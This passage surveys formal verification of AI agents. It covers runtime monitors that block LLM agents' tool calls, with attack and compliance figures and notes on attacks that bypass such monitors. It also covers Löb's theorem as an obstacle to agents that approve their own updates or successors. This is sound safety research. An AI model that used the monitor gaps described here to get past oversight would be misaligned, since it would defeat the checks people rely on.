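This changes if the run has to end. Xiao and colleagues describe an agent that must send a confirmation after each refund. A missing confirmation is pending while the session is open. At the end of the session, the monitor prompts the agent to send any outstanding confirmations and records a failure if it does not. Costantini instead attaches time limits to the temporal operators, so a property can require something to happen between moments m and n. The agent checks these properties at intervals while it runs and tries to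 repair the situation when one fails. Both approaches replace "eventually" with a deadline that someone has to choose. With a limit of 20 steps, a robot that would have cleaned the room at step 21 counts as a failure.

### Language models as choosers

In an agent built on a large language model, most of the choices are made outside the program. The model generates text, and a surrounding program searches it for tool calls, such as a request to issue a refund, executes them, and adds the results to the model's next input. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop with transition rules much like those of SimpleAPL. A configuration contains the model's input and output, the pending tool call and the tool's result. There are no planning goal rules, and SimpleAPL's transition rule for adopting a plan is replaced by one that accepts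 whatever text the model returns.

Several proofs about such agents therefore concern the surrounding program and allow the model to make any choice. *Containment Verification* lets the model output any action of the right type and uses the program verifier Dafny to prove that the surrounding layer enforces its policy in every case. The proof covers PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

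*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves a similar result for several agents that share data. In one example, the system has a budget of $100,000, one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000, and neither sees what the other is doing. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it. In Sterling's architecture, agents can only propose changes, and a central component that sees everything accepts a change only if it preserves all the declared invariants. The theorem holds for arbitrary proposals in any order. It does not establish liveness, because a component that rejected every proposal would also preserve the invariants. Sterling leaves liveness to a separate paper.

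Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, enforces rules about the order of actions, for instance that the agent must authenticate a customer before looking up an order. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the run so far and uses an automated solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If the solver finds none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. Kamath and colleagues prove that after each tool call Agent-C lets through, some continuation could still satisfy the rules, and that every session that ends normally has complied with all of them. The solver does not check whether the model will ever produce such a continuation, so a session can also end in an error state with some rules unsatisfied. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools. If an employee edits an order between the check and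 the refund, the money may go to the wrong account.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies a smaller component, a policy function that decides whether to allow an action. A language model writes the function along with its precondition and postcondition, and a program verifier proves the resulting Hoare triple. At run time, a language model reads the agent's messages and fills in the function's arguments. Suppose the function decides who may see which hospital records. If the model extracts the wrong role for the user, a correct function gives the wrong answer, as the vacuum cleaner did when it was wrong about its room. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a person still has to check that the generated conditions express what the user meant.

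*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a language for run-time rules and supports it with experiments instead of theorems. A rule consists of a trigger, conditions and a response. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop. A rule's response can also be to ask the user or to have the language model re-examine its plan, and then the rule's effect depends on the user's or model's answer.

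| Source | Measure | Without enforcement | With enforcement | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | compliance with customer-service rules | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Miculicich and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | successful attacks on the agent | 51.9% | 0% | 42.1% → 63.3% (under attack) |
| Xiao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | forbidden tasks correctly blocked | 32% | 98% | 91% → 90% |
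| Wang and colleagues, household robot | hazardous instructions carried out | 0% to 79%, depending on the hazard | 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% (safe tasks) |

The theorem about Agent-C predicts full compliance, so the more informative result is that the agent also completed slightly more tasks. The figures for VeriGuard provide little evidence about the value of its proofs. A language model that simply judged each action also stopped every attack, though the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof.

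Xiao and colleagues also repeated their test with a weaker model. When they put the rules in the model's instructions instead of a monitor, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45%. With the monitor it stayed at 98%, as one would expect if the guarantee does not depend on the model making the choices. However, the monitor checks only tool calls, and in a separate test on recorded attacks, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent, and others worked through its written reply.

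Blocking bad actions does not ensure that the agent finishes its task acceptably. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of run-time monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one study, enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other ways to break the rules, and in most settings they finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues caution that this low figure comes from a single study, and it may not be typical, since Xiao and colleagues had a much better result with rules that covered whole procedures. Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. A monitor enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one, and on one benchmark, language models correctly translated at most 34.2% of natural-language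 descriptions into a formal planning language.

### Getting the plan in writing

Work on liveness for these agents is at an earlier stage. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) states 30 temporal-logic properties, including liveness and fairness, but leaves checking them against code to future work.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes liveness checkable by having the model write its whole plan, including its choices, in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python. Before any tool runs, a model checker tests the plan against formulas of computation tree logic (CTL), in which AF ψ means that every run eventually reaches ψ and EF ψ means that some run does. For example, an agent that handles security alerts must eventually resolve or escalate every incident for which it opens a ticket. If a plan can end without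 doing either, the checker returns a counterexample, which the model uses to repair the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven requirements for this agent and, for each, a plan that violates it. Their checker caught all seven plans, while a simple monitor that looked at one call at a time caught only one. This difference is expected, because they had designed the requirements to be beyond such a monitor. Their method also fully covered 22 of 28 existing policies for office, banking and travel agents. Most of the other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, and a monitor still has to check those.

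The checker cannot determine how often a loop will repeat, so it treats each loop as a free choice between another round and leaving. A safety property that holds for all these choices holds for the real plan. Unless the checker also assumes fairness, a liveness property fails if the required action comes after a loop, because one of the runs it considers never leaves the loop. Possibility properties are again unreliable, because the checker follows both branches of an *if* even when one can never be taken. Nikolaou and colleagues use the possibility operator EF to translate some user requests, such as that the agent must still be able to change the password after checking the transactions. A plan would pass this check even if it changed the password only under a condition that can never be true.

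Even a proof of AF shows only that every run reaches the call to resolve the incident. Whether the call succeeds depends on the tool, just as the effect of *suck* depends on the filter.

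## What happens when the agent deliberates by proving things about itself?

In every proof so far, the developer has proved something about the robot, while the robot has only looked up its beliefs and applied its rules. An agent could instead do the proving itself and take an action only when it has proved that the action is safe. This becomes difficult when the agent has to prove something about its own later proofs.

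In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that decide whether to build a successor or rewrite themselves. They wanted an agent to approve successors with goals and ways of deciding very similar to its own, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward formalism prevents this, a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb.

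### A robot that wants an update

Suppose a vacuum cleaner works at the top of some stairs. It makes a move only if it has found a proof, in a formal theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic, that the move is safe. If it finds no proof it waits, which is always safe. The manufacturer offers an update with the same rule and the same theory but a faster proof search. The robot may install it only after proving that this is safe too. (The set-up simplifies one by Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, whose agent leaves its default action only for one that provably has at least the same expected utility.)

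Write Prov(φ) for the statement, expressed in arithmetic, that T has a proof of φ. The natural argument for the update, for any move m, is

```
(1)  the updated robot makes m  →  m is waiting, or Prov(m is safe)
(2)  waiting is safe
(3)  Prov(m is safe)  →  m is safe
(4)  the updated robot makes m  →  m is safe
```

The robot can prove (1) by reading the update's code, and (4) follows from the other three. Line (3) is the claim that T is sound for statements about safety. The developer believes this, since otherwise they would have chosen another theory, but the robot has to derive it in T.

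### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Löb proved that T can derive such a line only where nobody needs it:

if T ⊢ Prov(φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- **P1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov(φ).
- **P2.** T ⊢ Prov(φ → χ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(χ)).
- **P3.** T ⊢ Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself. By a construction of Gödel's, the diagonal lemma, there is a ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ). In words, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now assume T ⊢ Prov(φ) → φ and derive, in T:

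```
1.  ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ)                     choice of ψ
2.  Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ) → φ)           1, P1, P2
3.  Prov(ψ) → (Prov(Prov(ψ)) → Prov(φ))   2, P2
4.  Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ)                     3, P3
5.  Prov(ψ) → φ                           4, assumption
6.  ψ                                     5, choice of ψ
7.  Prov(ψ)                               6, P1
8.  φ                                     5, 7
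```

If φ is a contradiction, Prov(φ) → φ means that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

For the robot, T therefore proves line 3 only for moves that T already proves safe. The robot could prove each of the update's possible moves safe, but a faster search is meant to find proofs that the old one hasn't found. The developer also can't build line 3 into T as an axiom for every move, because T would then prove that every move is safe, including driving off the top step.

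The robot faces the same obstacle even if it keeps its old code. Whether it is safe to go into the next room depends on what the robot will do there, which depends on what it will prove there. Fallenstein and Soares therefore treat a decision not to self-modify like any other action.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much either. For one fixed limit, the robot can establish line 3 by checking every proof up to that length, but the update is supposed to save that work. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded version of Löb's theorem. If a single argument shows, for all large k, that a statement is true whenever it has a proof of length k or less, then the statement has such a proof when k is large enough.

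Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, can read its opponent's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose two copies play each other, and let φ be "both cooperate". If φ is provable, each copy finds a proof and cooperates, so T proves Prov(φ) → φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ, so both cooperate. The implication holds because the programs are written to cooperate when they find a proof, whereas no code makes a move safe in response to a proof that it is safe.

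### The danger of too much trust

Wanting line 3 regardless of the consequences would be a mistake. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

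They call this the procrastination paradox. "The button is eventually pressed" is a liveness property, so no finite delay violates it, and the agent can justify each delay by the next one. An agent that uses standard set theory (ZFC) cannot derive line 3, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same paradox for a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

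### Changing the theory

Löb's theorem applies to a theory that asserts its own soundness, so the simplest way around it is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". A robot that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven updates it has reached T₀ and cannot approve another successor. Starting with a higher theory only postpones this. A robot that starts at T₆₀ and updates once a month reaches T₀ after five years.

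Fallenstein and Soares report that the numbering can also go up, in an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each Tₙ proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁ for a restricted class of claims, those of the form "at every time t, …", where a computer can check the rest for any given t. "The robot has not fallen down the stairs by time t" qualifies if the environment is computable. The method therefore covers safety properties with checkable violations, but not the liveness property "eventually pressed". It also covers some goals about total reward. If later rewards count for less and the weights have a finite sum, a false claim that one action's total is at least as high as another's can be detected after finitely many steps.

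Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach lets every successor keep the same theory. The theory has a symbol κ for a natural number that it never specifies, and for every φ an axiom

κ > 0 ∧ Prov(φ(κ)) → φ(κ − 1).

Let φ(κ) be "the robot does not fall in the next κ steps". If κ is 0, φ(κ) is trivially true. If κ is positive, the updated robot acts only on a proof that it will not fall in the next κ steps, and by the axiom, this guarantees that it will not fall in the next κ − 1 steps. The old robot takes one step to install the update, which brings the total back to κ, so it can approve the update.

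The axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. At 0 they require nothing. If they are true at n, then everything the theory proves is true at n, which is what they require at n + 1. An outsider can therefore conclude that the robot never falls, but the robot can't, because its theory does not prove that κ is at least 1. If it did, Löb's theorem would make the theory inconsistent. The agent also can't justify putting off pressing the button, because it would have to prove that it will press the button at most κ steps from now, which is false if κ is 0.

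*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the tiling paper's two infinite constructions never let the agents' deductive power fall below a set level. It instead adds a predicate for "assertible", which lets a system prove that its theorems are assertible. A robot could then approve a successor whose moves are all assertibly safe. But if T also proved that assertibly safe moves are safe, line 3 would follow, so for most moves the robot is guaranteed only something weaker than safety.

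### High confidence instead of proof

People trust their own future reasoning without being certain of it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of *Logical Induction* (2016), shows how an algorithm can do this. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises them day by day. Its defining condition is that if the probabilities are treated as prices for bets, no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. For example, the inductor gives a very distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being 7 until it has time to compute the digit.

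A first attempt at self-trust would be that, given that its later self will be more than 95% sure of φ, the inductor is now at least 95% sure of φ. This fails for the sentence "my later self will be less than 95% sure of this". Given that the later self is more than 95% sure, the sentence is false, and today's probability should be close to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the threshold. For a probability p, their theorem is

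E[1(φ) · Ind(P_later(φ) > p)] ≳ p · E[Ind(P_later(φ) > p)].

E is today's expectation, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p, so it never reveals today exactly which side of p that probability is on. The sign ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as the inductor runs.

This is trust, which is stronger than expecting no change in belief on average. An agent that is 50% sure of φ can expect no change on average even if it expects its later self to believe φ exactly when φ is false. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this trust by any particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known convergence bounds are poor. Their inductor also wastes resources and makes no decisions. Even with high confidence in each update, confidence in the whole series falls as updates accumulate. If each of a hundred updates has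 an independent 1% chance of being bad, the probability that all of them are good is only 37%.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also model how the agent makes decisions. Following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, they study agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and only its outward behaviour affects the outcome. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and has no later self to trust.

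Their main theorem covers an agent that decides case by case without knowing its later choices. It needs five assumptions, one of which is that each modification changes the agent's response to a single observation. Another is that the agent knows, or overestimates, the value of its best later choice before knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that an error in this assumption carries over to the conclusion without growing. The theorem gives an agent reasons not to modify itself, whereas the vacuum cleaner's goal was to improve its proof search.

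### Does the agent need a proof?

Engineers rarely ask for a proof before accepting an update to an AI system. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that current systems use test suites, reward models or automated reviewers to make that decision. Löb's theorem does not apply to a test suite. Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect an AI to use it when it requires very high confidence in a successor's source code.

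Dropping proofs does not remove self-reference, though. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that always reaches a verdict, and an update that runs the gate on itself. The update works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So every such gate either accepts some update that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. This limit is mild, since a cautious gate can avoid the first mistake and make only the second. With a time limit and a finite list of proposals, a gate can try them all, but it then measures only performance within the limit. If the test lasts ten minutes, each update in a series could make the agent clean more in the first ten minutes but less over the whole day.

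For many safety properties, the agent does not need to determine whether its later proofs can be trusted. A move is "safe" here if it keeps the robot at least 10 cm from the stairs and leaves its proof checker unchanged. The robot can prove that one move is safe without assuming anything about its later proofs. The developer, who trusts T, then concludes by induction that the robot always keeps its distance. The faster proof search is harmless because it only proposes moves, like the arbitrary chooser in the previous section, and each move must still pass the old checker. However, this robot can never replace its checker, and a goal that depends on a long plan may not reduce to a condition on single moves.

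### Why the dynamic logics can be complete

None of this contradicts the completeness theorems for SimpleAPL, which show that the logic proves every formula true in all the models. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about whether a theory proves or refutes every sentence. The SimpleAPL logic doesn't, since it neither proves nor refutes *B room1*, which is true in some states and false in others.

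Löb's theorem comes closer. If we read Prov(φ) as [vac*]φ, "φ is true after any number of plans", then P1, P2 and P3 all hold, and [vac*]φ → φ is derivable for every φ because the robot may carry out no plans. If the logic also had a sentence ψ equivalent to [vac*]ψ → φ for each φ, we could use the eight lines above to derive every formula. It has no such sentences. Its formulas describe beliefs and goals before and after a run, and none of them refers to itself or to a derivation. A programmer could add a proposition *proved_safe* to the belief base, but no axiom would connect it to a proof.

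*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of belief, including KD45, become inconsistent once they can express self-reference, and proposes two weaker ones that remain consistent. The problem in KD45 is the axiom that beliefs are consistent. This axiom amounts to B⊥ → ⊥, where B means "the agent believes" and ⊥ is a contradiction, and ⊥ follows from it by Löb's argument.

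A SimpleAPL program cannot use its beliefs to search for proofs of unlimited length either, because it has only finitely many combinations of beliefs and goals. A robot running it could search only for proofs up to some fixed size, and a developer could verify that search from outside like any other program. To search for proofs of any length, an agent needs unlimited storage, such as the two counters that made checking impossible in general.
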